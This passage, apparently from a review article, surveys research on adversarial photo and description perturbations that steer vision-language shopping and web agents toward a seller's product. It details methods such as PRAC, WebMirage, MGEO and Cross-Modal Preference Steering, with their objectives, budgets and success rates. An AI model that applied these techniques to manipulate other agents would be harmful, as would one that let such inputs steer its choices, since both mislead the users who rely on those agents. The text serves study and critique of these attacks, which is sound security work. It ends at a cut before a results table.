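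Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence about things other than faces, and they also attacked newer models. They took 100 random pairs of pictures from a dataset made for a 2017 competition on adversarial images, and moved the first picture in each pair towards the second. Their method differs mainly in how it computes each step. It averages the gradients from ten crops of the photo, which keeps the part that the crops have in common. The gradient from a single crop is very unstable, since shifting the crop slightly can change the gradient almost completely.

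At 16/255, the attack succeeded on 60% of the pictures with GPT-6 Astra, 61% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether each answer carried the target's content, including its own answers. When an answer had to match every keyword that people had assigned to the target, the rates fell to 20%, 16% and 48%. The answers often described something like the target but missed its details, which would be enough to pass a product off as "an expensive watch" but not as "a Rolex Submariner".

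The success rate again depended heavily on the perturbation budget. On the GPT-6 models, it fell to 44–51% at 8/255 and to at most 20% at 4/255. So the newest models are harder to mislead with faint perturbations but still vulnerable to stronger ones.

None of these experiments had a model choose between products. Earlier attacks were much less effective at changing a model's choices than at changing what it perceived, and the 2024 CLIP attack had no effect on the choices of the agents in Seip and Hein's shop. The 60% figure is therefore not an estimate of the selection rate a seller could expect.

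A modest single-attempt success rate offers less protection than it seems to, because a seller can try repeatedly and needs only one photo that works. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can test pictures privately, for instance through a model's API, and publish only a successful one. Gemini's targeted rate of 22% was the lowest of the four. If each new target had an independent 22% chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten would work would be 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92%. The true figure would be lower, because some product photos are harder to manipulate successfully than others, so repeated attempts with the same photo are unlikely to be independent.

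### Words in the photo

Readable text is the most serious obstacle to this attack, because a perturbation that changes what an object looks like can leave the words on it legible. Zhang and colleagues used a larger perturbation budget for boxes of medicine, but the models' responses still often included the name printed on the box.

They had the same problem with screenshots of news articles, where they wanted the model to mistake the person in the photo for Elon Musk. The attack failed on every model they tried when they perturbed only the photo, but it worked on several when they perturbed the whole screenshot, including the text. However, if the user asked what the article said about the person, the model read the headline, looked up the article and gave the right name.

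A seller is limited to the version of the attack that failed. Sellers can change the listing image, but the marketplace renders the title, price and reviews as ordinary text. Perturbing the photo can't blur that text, so the model can still read "candy watch" in the title. The 2024 CLIP attack also did far worse when the image was small and appeared beside accurate text.

A news article names the person outright, while a listing's title may say only "men's watch, black, water resistant", which fits a luxury watch as well as a cheap one. Perceptual substitution should work best when the text could describe several different products. Sellers of unbranded watches, shoes or furniture therefore have the most opportunity to use it, while sellers of books or boxed medicine have very little. The attack is also better suited to qualities that shoppers judge by eye, such as finish or style, than to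 facts that a title usually states, such as size or brand.

### Traces in the picture and in the answer

Even at 4/255 or 8/255, attacks on CLIP encoders tend to leave faint patterns that a careful viewer can notice at high resolution, though their visibility varies a lot from photo to photo. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these patterns are connected with the attack's success on models it was not optimised against. When they started from random pixels and optimised towards the words "Elon Musk is smoking", a figure resembling Musk appeared, along with readable fragments of the words. A perturbation may mislead many different models because it draws a faint version of the target into the picture.

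If so, sellers face a trade-off, since a fainter pattern would transfer less well. They can reduce this trade-off by choosing a target that already resembles their product, or by penalising visible changes during optimisation. Zhang and colleagues did neither systematically, so their pictures are probably more conspicuous than necessary. A seller can also tolerate a few suspicious shoppers as long as most of the sales go through.

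Models can notice traces of tampering in a photo and still misread what it shows. When Claude, Grok and ChatGPT were shown a portrait beside its perturbed copy, all three took the pictures for two different people, but they correctly identified the manipulated one when asked. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar with o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that reasons about images. In some cases it remarked on suspicious artefacts in the picture and then answered as if the target were there. A shopping agent is in a worse position than the models in the portrait test, because it has no original photo for comparison and nobody has asked it to look for tampering.

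The model's explanation can also expose the attack. When Grok recommended the worn-out shoes, it praised their "Air Jordan styling", which would puzzle a user looking at unbranded shoes. The researchers also altered a photo of Tylenol, a common painkiller, to look more like the acne drug Roaccutane to the model. When asked an open question about safety in pregnancy, Grok gave a long answer that named Roaccutane. When also asked to answer in a single sentence, it gave the same wrong verdict without naming the drug.

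A seller can't add that request, but shoppers often want short answers, and the user in the Atlas test asked for a single word. Agents that complete the purchase themselves may show the user even less. In the click-by-click design described at the start, the software discards the model's reasoning, so the user would never see a sentence about Air Jordans.

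## Photos and descriptions optimised together to look like the best choice

A seller can also try to make a product look like the best of its kind without changing what it appears to be. For example, a perturbation can move the embedding of a speaker's photo towards a phrase like "best speaker". This avoids the conflict with accurate text that hampers perceptual substitution, because a title like "Bluetooth speaker, black" fits an excellent speaker as well as a poor one. Sellers also write their own descriptions, so they can make the same claim there.

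Two papers optimise the photo and the text together. Jiang and colleagues apply their method, Cross-Modal Preference Steering, to agents whose inner workings the seller doesn't see. In *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) use their method, MGEO, to calculate both edits on the same model that ranks the products. The results in both papers support the claim that an altered photo can sometimes add to the text's effect, which is weaker than both teams' claim that image and text strengthen each other.

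### Towards "best" and away from "skip this"

In perceptual substitution, the attacker has a picture of another product to imitate. No picture shows what "best" looks like, so Jiang and colleagues use a pair of phrases, as the 2024 CLIP attack did, one to move towards and one to move away from. They maximise

distance(photo, negative phrase) − distance(photo, target phrase)

within a budget of 8/255. These are straight-line distances between embeddings. The surrogates are 19 public CLIP models, and each round uses a random 12 of them to save computing time.

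Many CLIP models accept only images of 224 by 224 pixels, and earlier attacks shrank the photo to fit. Jiang and colleagues keep the photo at its original size and take random crops that fit the encoder. They average the gradients from these crops, as Zhao and colleagues do, so the perturbation should also work better if the agent's software resizes or crops the photo.

To check that such perturbations transfer, they tried to make models mistake one object for another in everyday photos. This worked on GPT-4.1 in 62.5% of attempts on average, ranging from 95% between cats and dogs to 45% between bicycles and motorcycles. The averages were 70% for Qwen-2.5-VL and 30% for Mistral's Pixtral-Large. In one case, GPT-4o described a half-eaten apple next to a flip phone as a partly peeled orange. The scoring was generous, since an answer could count as a success if it only rejected the original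 object.

It is harder to know which phrase will make an agent buy a speaker. GPT-4.1 suggested pairs of phrases, some general ("best choice") and some written for a particular picture ("A vivid poster of a romantic movie"). To score a pair, the researchers perturbed a photo accordingly and showed the page to an open Qwen model, which had to choose among items numbered 1 to 8 by answering with a single number. Because the model is open, they could read the probability it gave each number and detect effects too small to change its answer. If the perturbed photo belongs to item 5 and that item's probability rises from 12% to 15%, the pair has some value even though the model still picks item 2.

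The winning pair was "Best {category}", with the product category filled in, and "Skip this". Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that VLMs have biases about categories that an attacker can exploit. CLIP may instead have learned what photos look like when the words "best speaker" accompany them on the web, which would often be photos from adverts and reviews. The paper tests neither explanation. Qwen-2.5-VL was also one of the four models they later attacked, so the attack on Qwen had an advantage that a seller facing a closed model wouldn't have.

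The full method alternates between editing the description and editing the photo. In each cycle, GPT-4.1 writes a new description and a pair of phrases to match it, and gradient steps then perturb the photo towards the target phrase. The agent chooses from the page with both edits, and GPT-4.1 uses that choice as feedback for the next cycle. The description must keep its original meaning and contain no false claims. A seller could run this loop by giving the agent typical requests and seeing what it picks.

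### What 100 rounds can show

In the shopping experiment, each page showed eight products from the VisualWebArena shop, and the user made a general request that several of them met, such as adding a Bluetooth speaker to the cart. The agent received the screenshot, a copy with numbered boxes, and the text that a screen-parsing program had extracted. Jiang and colleagues chose the product to promote at random and ran 100 rounds for each model and method. Because the choice was random, the expected clean rate is 12.5% (one in eight), even if the agent picks some products far more often than others. The clean rate in any set of 100 rounds could easily fall anywhere between 6% and 19%.

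The table shows the selection rates. The "boast" column covers a cruder attack, where the description only claims that the product is the best. The last column shows the gain from adding the photo to the optimised text, with a 95% margin of error calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Boast | Optimised text | Text and photo | Gain from the photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 67% | 71% | 4 ± 13 points |
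| GPT-4.1-Mini | 57% | 61% | 62% | 1 ± 13 points |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 28% | 33% | 41% | 8 ± 13 points |
| Pixtral-Large | 17% | 17% | 21% | 4 ± 11 points |

The margins come from the standard error of a rate p measured over n trials, which is √(p(1 − p)/n). For GPT-4.1's rates of 67% and 71%, this gives 4.7 and 4.5 points. The standard error of the difference is √(4.7² + 4.5²), or about 6.5 points, and the 95% margin is roughly twice that. The photo's true effect on GPT-4.1 could therefore range from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 17. An 80% chance of detecting a real gain of four points would have required about 2,100 rounds with each method.

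This calculation treats the two sets of rounds as independent. If both methods ran on the same pages, a page-by-page comparison would be more precise, but the paper reports only totals.

Jiang and colleagues also ran the experiment with eight movie posters per page. Adding the perturbed poster to the text attack changed the selection rate by 0, 3, 6 and 2 points on the same four models. Across both experiments, the combined attack did at least as well as text alone in all eight comparisons. The average gain was 3.5 points, with a margin of error of about 4.6. The photo probably helps a little, but these data can't rule out that it has no benefit.

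The optimised text clearly works on the two GPT models. It raises the product's selection rate with GPT-4.1 from about 12.5% to 67%, but the boast does equally well without any optimisation. The argument for optimising is concealment, since GPT-4.1 could pick out nearly every boastful listing when asked to find the manipulated one. With Pixtral, optimised text reached only 17% in the shop, which could be chance.

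### The photo on its own

In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues left the text unchanged but used a different attack on the photo. They perturbed it to match common searches, such as "marble table" or "Nike shoes", and several listings on the page fit the user's request. This is closer to perceptual substitution than to making a product look like the best choice. The paper doesn't report how often agents selected a product when its photo was perturbed towards "best" and its description was left unchanged.

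In this test, GPT-4.1's selection rate rose from 11.8% to 18.8%, while Qwen-2.5-VL's rose from 6.5% to 25.3%. The paper doesn't state the number of trials, but if it was the same for all four rates, it was at least 170. With 170 trials, GPT-4.1's picks would have risen from 20 to 32, and Qwen's from 11 to 43.

On that assumption, Qwen's gain of 19 points has a margin of about 7.5, so the photo affected its choices. GPT-4.1's gain of 7 points has a margin of nearly 8, so chance could just about explain it. Another reason for caution is that GPT-4.1's clean rate, measured with unaltered photos, differs by almost five points within the same table. It was 11.8% in this test but 7.1% when Jiang and colleagues tested the 2024 CLIP attack for comparison.

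The effect on GPT-4.1 is small, given that the same kind of perturbation changed how it interpreted the image in most of the object swaps. The competing listings probably explain part of this. If the user asks for a marble table and several tables on the page are already marble, a perturbation that makes another table look like marble to the model only makes it as suitable as those tables.

### MGEO

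Du and colleagues attack a VLM that ranks products. The model receives ten product photos, then the products' names and descriptions, and a request such as "I am looking for a high-quality mop." It outputs a list from most to least recommended. Each photo is a separate image, whereas in the other experiment the photos were small parts of a screenshot.

Du and colleagues test only Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the attacker has white-box access to it. They acknowledge that a real seller would have to use a public model as a surrogate for the platform's secret one, but they don't test whether the edits transfer. They calculate each edit for a specific request and set of competing listings, which also makes the task easier than a real seller's.

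The attack alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the photo fixed and improve a short text added to the end of the description. Words don't change by small amounts as pixels do, so the method gives every possible word a score at each position and adjusts the scores with gradients. At the end it picks the highest-scoring words. The optimisation favours text that puts the seller's product first and reads fluently, and it penalises giveaway words such as "top" and "recommend".
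2. Keep the new text fixed and perturb the photo, again to make a ranking with the seller's product first more likely. Two penalties limit the damage. One applies when neighbouring pixels change by different amounts, which would look like noise. The other grows with the total size of the changes and counts changes to the product more heavily than changes to the background.

The next round starts with the altered photo and adjusts the text to suit it. The penalties discourage large changes, but MGEO sets no hard limit such as a perturbation budget of 8/255.

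The products came from ten Amazon categories, with 10 to 15 products in each, and each product was the attack's target in turn. The optimised text alone moved a product up by 0.73 places on average, the optimised photo alone by 1.30, and the two together by 2.25. The average starting position in a list of ten is 5.5, so the combined attack achieved half of the largest possible average gain of 4.5 places.

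An average gain in rank may not lead to more sales. In one example, a set of mop pads that cost $69.99, the highest price on the list, rose from ninth place to fourth. A flat mop from a rival brand, O-Cedar, rose from sixth to first, although the attacker hadn't changed its listing, so an agent that buys the top recommendation would have bought the rival's mop. Both products keep clean and dirty water apart, and the model's new answer listed this as a strength of both, so the attack may have made the model give the feature more weight.

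The photo attack also tends to work better when its changes are more visible. The combined attack gained 1.53 places with strong penalties on the photo and 2.25 with the moderate penalties of the main experiment. Without the penalty on the size of the changes, it gained 2.72, but the photos were visibly distorted. Even with moderate penalties, some products rose only when the damage was easy to see. One went from last to first with a photo that Du and colleagues count as a failure. They don't report how many of the successful photos would pass inspection.

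Removing both penalties lowered the gain to 2.29 places. Du and colleagues suspect that the photo had become too closely tuned to an answer that starts with "1." and the product's name. In use, the model often starts with an introductory sentence instead, which apparently broke the attack. An attack that fails for this reason might also fail if the platform worded its instructions differently.

### The comparison with ordinary polishing

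Many sellers already use AI to improve their listings, so Du and colleagues compared MGEO with this kind of polishing. GPT-4o-mini wrote an addition to the description, and an OpenAI image model edited the photo, for instance by replacing the background. The polished listings rose only 0.30 places on average, and they fell in two categories, keyboards and non-stick pans. MGEO moved one basketball from third place to first, while polishing left it third. MGEO's text for the ball was clumsier than the polished version, with phrases such as "crafted with for young athletes".

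Du and colleagues conclude that better-looking content isn't enough and that an attack has to target the model's ranking. This conclusion is probably too strong. The polishing models had no information about the ranking and made only one attempt, whereas MGEO could calculate the effect of every change. A seller could easily do better by trying several versions and keeping the one that ranks highest. Jiang and colleagues did this with descriptions and got large effects, and *Visual Persuasion* does something similar with visible edits to photos.

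The text half of the comparison also seems to depend on what the attacker knows. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with MGEO, tested 15 ways of editing text to move an item up a list, using 729 items. One was StealthRank, the method that MGEO adapts for its text. When the attackers didn't know the wording of the platform's ranking instructions, the gradient-based methods gained only the equivalent of 0.1 to 0.3 places in a list of ten. The six best styles of ordinary rewriting gained 0.7 to 1.1 places without using the ranking model.

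Du and colleagues found that gradient-optimised text worked better than polished text, but Nimase and colleagues found the reverse under more realistic conditions. They mainly used a different model and tested no photos, so their result doesn't show whether MGEO's photos would do any better.

### Do the photo and the text reinforce each other?

If the two edits reinforce each other, together they should gain more than the sum of their separate gains. Du and colleagues say that MGEO does this, and the averages support the claim. The edits gained 0.73 and 1.30 places separately, a total of 2.03, while the combined attack gained 2.25. The results for each category are less clear. The table shows the average number of places gained, and a minus sign means the products fell.

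| Category | Text | Photo | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby stroller | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Basketball | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Chips | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Desk lamp | 2.2 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Juice | 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Keyboard | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Lipstick | 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Mop | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Non-stick pan | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
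| Yoga mat | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The combined attack's effect was larger than the sum of the separate photo and description effects in four categories, equal to it in two and smaller in four. Excluding strollers, the average difference was zero. For desk lamps, adding the optimised photo to the optimised description made the attack less effective.

Du and colleagues' view that the photo and text reinforce each other has some merit. A product in second place can rise only one place, and this limit holds the combined attack back more than the separate ones, so it could hide some reinforcement. But Du and colleagues don't say how many optimisation steps each attack received, so the combined attack may have had more. The data much better support the simpler conclusion that adding the photo helps. It improved on text alone in nine of the ten categories, by 1.5 places on average.

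Jiang and colleagues also claim that the two edits amplify each other, but their data show no sign of this and, if anything, suggest the opposite. On its own, the perturbed photo multiplied Qwen's odds of picking the product by about 4.9. If it had the same effect when added to the optimised text, the selection rate would have risen from 33% to about 71%, but it rose only to 41%. The comparison is rough because the test of photos alone used different target phrases.

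The papers' results also differ on which edit matters more. In the agent experiment it is the text, while in MGEO the photo gains almost twice as much as the text. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. MGEO perturbs the photo using the ranking model's own gradients, with no fixed budget, and shows the model each photo as a separate image. Its method for writing text produces awkward phrases. Jiang and colleagues have GPT-4.1 write the descriptions with feedback from the agent, but they have to optimise the photo on surrogate models, and it occupies only a small part of a screenshot. A seller who faces a closed commercial agent is in much the same position as Jiang and colleagues, who got nearly all of their gain from the rewritten description.

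## Perturbations computed on the agent's own model

A seller with white-box access to the agent's model can calculate how each pixel of a product photo affects the agent's answer. The seller can also read values inside the model that ordinary users never see, such as its attention weights. Attacks that use this access have much larger effects than those computed on surrogate models. In one experiment on four open models, the average selection rate rose from about 21% to 84%.

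White-box access is realistic when a shopping agent is built on an open model. Anyone can download Qwen3-VL, GLM-4.6V or Kimi-VL, and Seip and Hein point out that their licences let companies build commercial products on them. All three were trained on screenshots of software, so companies can use them as agents directly. A seller who guesses the right base model can compute the perturbation on their own copy. However, Seip and Hein's photos had almost no effect on the two closed models they tried.

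The calculation has to cover everything that happens between the photo file and the agent's answer. The page displays the photo as a thumbnail, and the agent's software resizes a screenshot of the page and cuts it into patches. Standard image-processing code doesn't produce gradients, so Seip and Hein, as well as Han and colleagues, rewrote these steps in a form that does.

### Why "click 21" is a poor target

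The obvious approach, maximising the probability that the agent writes "click element 21", can promote the wrong product because labels can change between visits. If a rival's hoodie is number 21 next time, the perturbation will steer the agent to that hoodie. Agents that click on screen coordinates have the same problem, because the coordinates also depend on where the listing appears. Qian and Kang optimise coordinates, so their attacker needs the screenshot or a stable page layout.

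Seip and Hein directly attacked the agent's answer and found that a perturbation computed for one position didn't carry over to the others. Without averaging over many positions, the attack's selection rate fell by about 80%.

*Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) introduced Chameleon, an earlier attempt at the problem. Chameleon uses a language model to simulate many versions of a web page and computes the perturbation across all of them. Another term, "Attention Black Hole", encourages the agent's model to attend to the perturbed region. According to Han and colleagues, Chameleon's original target was a command to open a particular web address. That command stays the same wherever the image appears, whereas the command to click on a product changes with the image's location.

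A seller could instead target words that don't depend on position, such as the product's name in the agent's reasoning, as Seip and Hein's direct attack does. Their main method changes where the model's attention goes instead of targeting the wording of the answer. Han and colleagues recompute the correct label for every page.

### PRAC: drawing attention to one photo

Seip and Hein call their method PRAC, short for "preference redirection via attention concentration". Each layer of a model computes attention weights in many parallel units called attention heads. PRAC perturbs the photo so that its patches receive a larger share of the attention the model gives to the screenshot.

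For one word and one head, let A(photo) be the total weight on the patches of the seller's photo and A(page) the total weight on all the patches of the screenshot. PRAC then maximises

average of log(A(photo) / A(page))

over the chosen words and heads, every position on the page and many sets of competing listings. The perturbation budget is 8/255.

Dividing by A(page) means the score rises only if the photo takes attention away from the rest of the page. The logarithm favours perturbations that affect many heads. Suppose one perturbation gives the photo 50% of the visual attention in one head and 2% in another, while a second gives it 20% in both. A plain average favours the first, by 26% to 20%. Averaging the logarithms favours the second, because a very low share in any head sharply lowers the score.

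PRAC measures the model's attention during an answer, so it needs a sample answer. Seip and Hein take a recommendation that the model itself wrote and replace the product's name with that of the seller's product, which gives them a text the model could plausibly have produced. In their example, the text praises a pair of Nike shoes for design, comfort and brand reputation. Much of such a text, such as the statement that the search results have loaded, has little to do with the photos. PRAC therefore uses only the words that draw most on the screenshot, and only the attention heads that give the screenshot more than 5% of their weight.

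PRAC optimizes the photo for 500 steps at a single position, then for 2,500 steps at all five, averaging the gradients across positions at each step. The search replaces one competing product every 50 steps so that the perturbation can't depend on a particular set of competitors. Seip and Hein then test the best candidates against products they left out of the search and keep the photo that the agent picks most often.

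### Five products in a row

The mock shop displays five fashion products in a row, and the seller's photo covers 6.7% of the page. Seip and Hein perturbed 40 product photos from ten categories. They tested each photo on 25 pages per set of instructions, five for each position in the row, with competitors that hadn't appeared in the optimisation. In a typical request, the user asks the agent to buy a pair of sunglasses, choose the best option and explain the choice. The agent starts from a blank browser, and its input still includes its earlier screenshots when it chooses.

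The table gives each model's selection rate, calculated from the published results and averaged over five sets of instructions for the agent. Three sets require the agent to reason before each action, and the other two require only the action. EvoCUA is an open model trained specifically to operate computers.

| Model | Clean | PRAC | Direct attack | Adapted Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 20.3% | 88.7% | 51.1% | 28.8% |
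| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 22.9% | 79.3% | 57.8% | 24.7% |
| Kimi-VL | 19.0% | 97.7% | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| EvoCUA (8B) | 20.8% | 69.1% | 54.5% | 33.6% |
| Average | 20.7% | 83.7% | 61.1% | 31.1% |

The comparison with the direct attack is the most informative, because Seip and Hein gave that attack the same optimiser, averaging over positions and changing competitors as PRAC. Most of PRAC's 23-point lead therefore probably comes from targeting attention.

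PRAC's lead over the direct attack is especially large when Qwen3-VL acts without writing down its reasons. PRAC still reaches 80.8% in this setting, while the direct attack falls to 32.5%. Part of the reason is probably that the direct attack promotes a particular passage of reasoning that the agent no longer writes. That can't fully explain the drop, though, because the direct attack on Kimi-VL is equally effective with or without written reasoning.

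The Chameleon figures are little evidence of how well the original method works, because Seip and Hein cut its budget from 32/255 to 8/255 and replaced its simulated pages with a simpler random arrangement. They attribute its poor results to choosing a new position and four new competitors at every step, which leaves the gradient without a consistent direction. That is plausible, though the adapted Chameleon also used a more basic optimiser than the other two attacks. Chameleon also differs in measuring attention in a single layer, but PRAC's own tests suggest that this matters less. Restricting PRAC to that layer lowered its results by at most about five points when the agent wrote out its reasoning.

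PRAC also overcame the models' strong preference for the first product in the row. When asked only for an action, Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL nearly always picked that product on clean pages. Each test product was first on a fifth of the pages, so the models picked it about 20% of the time without an attack, regardless of its appearance. Position explained 97% of the variation in Qwen3-VL's choices on clean pages and 18% under attack. For Kimi-VL, that share fell from 100% to 42%.

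Some products were much easier to promote than others. When Qwen3-VL gave no reasons, the standard deviation between products was about 25 points. Products that the agents were already likely to choose usually gained the most reliable advantage, except with Kimi-VL, which picked nearly every perturbed product. A seller whose photo is already competitive would therefore probably get more from PRAC than one trying to promote an unpopular product.

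Photos have more influence in this shop than they would in a real one. Each listing has a name, a category and some sizes, but no price or reviews. Seip and Hein left out the prices because an agent might otherwise always choose the cheapest product. The agent has few reasons to prefer one t-shirt to another, which should make it easier to steer.

EvoCUA's results are also less certain than the others because it often kept scrolling without choosing anything. With one kind of instructions, 38% of its clean runs and 30% of its attacked runs were invalid. If every invalid clean run had ended in a pick and no invalid attacked run had, the pick rates would have been 50.9% for clean runs and 51.0% for attacked runs. The other combinations of model and instructions still show a clear effect under this worst-case assumption.

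### Does the attention cause the choice?

PRAC moves attention as intended. On average across the models, the perturbation raised the photo's share of the attention on the screenshot from 6.4% to 21.2%. The original share is close to the photo's 6.7% share of the page's area. Nearly four fifths of the visual attention still goes to the rest of the page, so the agent is still processing the competing listings.

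Attention also predicts choices on clean pages. Seip and Hein ranked the five photos by the attention they received and recorded the rank of the one the agent chose. If attention were unrelated to the choice, the average rank would be 3 (the paper gives 2.5, apparently by mistake). The averages ranged from 1.43 for Kimi-VL to 2.19 for EvoCUA. Under attack they fell to between 1.03 and 1.30, so the agents nearly always chose the photo that received the most attention.

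Seip and Hein say that the models whose clean choices follow attention most closely are the easiest to attack. This holds for the most vulnerable model, Kimi-VL, and the least vulnerable, EvoCUA, but not for the two in between. GLM-4.6V's choices follow attention more closely than Qwen3-VL's, yet the attack works better on Qwen3-VL.

None of this proves that attention alone causes the choice. A perturbation can attract attention only by changing the photo's vectors, which the model also uses to represent the product's appearance. Changing them might therefore make a shirt seem better as well as more prominent. To separate the two effects, researchers could force the model's attention onto an unaltered photo and see whether the agent picks it, but Seip and Hein don't report such a test.

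For a seller, the method's dependence on context matters more than its other details. Seip and Hein removed one component at a time in tests on Qwen3-VL with 12 of the products. Leaving the agent's earlier screenshots out of the optimisation lowered performance by 13 to 26 points, the largest drop. A perturbation therefore works better if the seller can predict roughly how the agent will reach the page. Using every word of the answer instead of the most visual ones lowered performance by 8 to 13 points. When they skipped the single-position start, the drop was 3 points with reasoning and 13 without. With only 12 products, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

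Halving the budget to 4/255 lowered the selection rate more than removing any component did. On the same products, the rate fell from 98.6% to 60.3% with the instructions used in the optimisation, and from 86.0% to 36.3% when the agent gave no reasons. Seip and Hein didn't retune the method for the smaller budget, so an attacker who did might recover some of the lost selection rate.

Larger models may also be somewhat harder to steer. PRAC reached 72–80% on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, compared with 81–94% on the 8-billion version. Seip and Hein suspect that the larger model needs more optimisation steps because it has more layers and attention heads, but they didn't test this. The newer Qwen3.5-9B replaces standard attention in three quarters of its layers. PRAC attacked the remaining quarter and still reached about 67%, against a clean rate of about 24%.

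### Eight places to stay

Seip and Hein repeated the experiment on a copy of Airbnb, where the agent had to book a place in London for two people. The page shows eight real listings with photos, ratings, room types and nightly prices, and each listing covers 4.9% of the page. The perturbation has to work in eight positions, and the agent has more information to help it resist. The average selection rate over ten target listings rose from 11.2% to 50.5%, compared with 31.2% for the direct attack.

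The models differed widely around that average. Qwen3-VL picked the perturbed listing 89.4% of the time, Kimi-VL 54.1%, EvoCUA 33.0% and GLM-4.6V 25.5%. GLM-4.6V had picked the perturbed product 79% of the time in the clothes shop.

Having more competitors explains only part of this drop. In the clothes shop, PRAC multiplied GLM-4.6V's odds of picking the product by about 13. The same factor on the lodging site would have raised the model's selection rate from 9.8% to nearly 60%. The model may have given more weight to the written details, or the smaller photo may have weakened the attack. Seip and Hein say they can't tell which. For Qwen3-VL, the attack raised the odds by a larger factor on the lodging site than in the shop, so extra information doesn't reliably protect an agent.

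Seip and Hein varied the competitors so that each target's price and rating usually ranked near the middle of the eight. Even if the photo determined the agent's choice, the agent was still choosing a reasonable place to stay, so the experiment doesn't show that a photo can make up for a bad offer.

### WebMirage: optimising only the command

Han and colleagues' method, WebMirage, targets the agent's answer, but the target changes with the page. They first identify "role slots", positions on the page that have the same function and nearly the same size, such as the cells of a product grid. At each step of the optimisation, WebMirage puts the seller's photo in a random slot and fills the others with competing images. It then rebuilds the list of clickable elements and looks up the photo's new label. If that label is 14, the target becomes "click 14".

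The perturbation has to stay the same on every page, so it can't contain the number 14. Presumably it makes the hoodie look like the best match, and the model then reads the number beside it as it would for any other product.

WebMirage also ignores the parts of the answer that the agent's software throws away. An attack that targets the full answer spends most of its effort on reproducing reasoning that never reaches the browser. Han and colleagues trace the answer through the agent's code to find which words end up in the browser command, and optimise only those. If y₁ to yₘ are the pieces of text that determine the command, the attack maximises

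average of log P(yⱼ | page, request, earlier text)

over the slots, the competing images and the m pieces. This shortened the average target from 88 tokens (words or parts of words) to 9.5.

The shorter target raised the average success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%. The optimisation also converged after an average of 441 passes over the data, whereas with the full answer as the target it hadn't converged after 1,500.

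WebMirage discards the model's reasoning because it has to make every targeted word more likely, and irrelevant words get in the way. PRAC uses the text only to measure where the model's attention goes, and it includes the reasoning because some of the words there depend heavily on the photos.

### Tests on public websites

Han and colleagues tested WebMirage on 2,250 tasks, 1,710 on 13 public websites and 540 in the VisualWebArena shop. The public sites include Amazon, Walmart and Airbnb, but only 630 of the 1,710 public-site tasks are retail. The others involve booking accommodation, finding tutors or hiring home help. The researchers replaced one image in their own browser, left the rest of the page unchanged, and uploaded no altered photos to the sites.

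The table shows how often the browser clicked the attacker's listing. The first two agents ran on five different VLMs, and the VisualWebArena agents used CogVLM. Every perturbation had a budget of 16/255.

| Agent | WebMirage | Adapted Chameleon | Adapted captioner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 90.0% | 16.7% | 14.5% |
| WebVoyager | 85.4% | 17.9% | 15.6% |
| VisualWebArena, page outline | 96.2% | 18.4% | 8.9% |
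| VisualWebArena, numbered boxes | 95.8% | 16.6% | 9.3% |
| Average | 91.9% | 17.4% | 12.1% |

These rates count only changed choices. Han and colleagues also excluded tasks that the agent couldn't complete without an attack. They measured the rates on page arrangements that WebMirage had used during optimisation, although with SeeAct the rates fell by only 2 to 8 points on unseen arrangements.

Chameleon was again at a disadvantage because Han and colleagues replaced its original web-address command with a click on one fixed label, a target that fails when labels change. WebMirage reached 70.4% even when it targeted the full answer, as long as it updated the label for each page. This suggests that most of WebMirage's lead over Chameleon comes from the changing label and the rearranged pages, and that the shorter target adds about 21 points. This division is rough because the methods also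 differ in other ways.

After the click, SeeAct usually completed the transaction, for an overall rate of 86.9%. It left the attacker's listing in only 25 of the 265 runs that failed at this stage.

Han and colleagues used 420 retail tasks, with four suitable products on the page, to test how much position and competitors affect the attack. With the seller's photo in a fixed position, the attack's success rate was 97.4% when one competitor was new and 91.4% when all three were. With the competitors fixed, it fell from 96.8% in the original position to 85.6% after three changes of position. When both varied, it was 80.0% after three changes. Moving the photo seems to weaken the attack more than changing the competitors does, but neither protects the agent much.

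The size of the thumbnail matters more. On test pages with four equally large pictures, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time when the seller's photo filled 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. This may help explain why WebMirage did worst on home services, where listings often have small photos. Requests for home services also tend to concern facts that a photo can't show, such as a babysitter's experience. Sellers normally can't control thumbnail size, so a shop that fits many small listings on a page is a harder target.

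The models in these tests are small and mostly old. On SeeAct, WebMirage fooled Qwen2-VL most often, at a rate of 92.5%, but that model is two generations behind the Qwen3-VL that Seip and Hein attacked. The results show what a well-informed attacker could do to these agents, and Han and colleagues present them as a worst case.

Nobody has tested PRAC and WebMirage on the same pages, and the headline figures make WebMirage look stronger than it may be. WebMirage succeeded on 73.2% of retail tasks at PRAC's budget of 8/255. PRAC's 83.7% includes pages where the agent would have picked the product anyway. Assuming the agent still picked the product on all of those pages, PRAC changed its choice on about 79% of the rest. The tests used different models and shops, so the six-point gap doesn't show that either method is better.

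### The store where Qwen held up

In one experiment, white-box attacks hardly affected one of the two models tested. Paredes La Torre (2026), in *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, built a small online store and gave commands such as "buy a sweater" to two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters. A program sent them screenshots and carried out the clicks they chose. Each combination of model and attack had 630 trials, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

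Two of the attacks used gradients from the agent's own model. They differed only in whether the search started from the original photo or from a random point within the perturbation budget. The third attack needed no access to the agent's model. It used four CLIP encoders as surrogates and moved the photo's embedding as far as possible from its original position, without targeting any particular product. The table shows how often the agent bought the right product.

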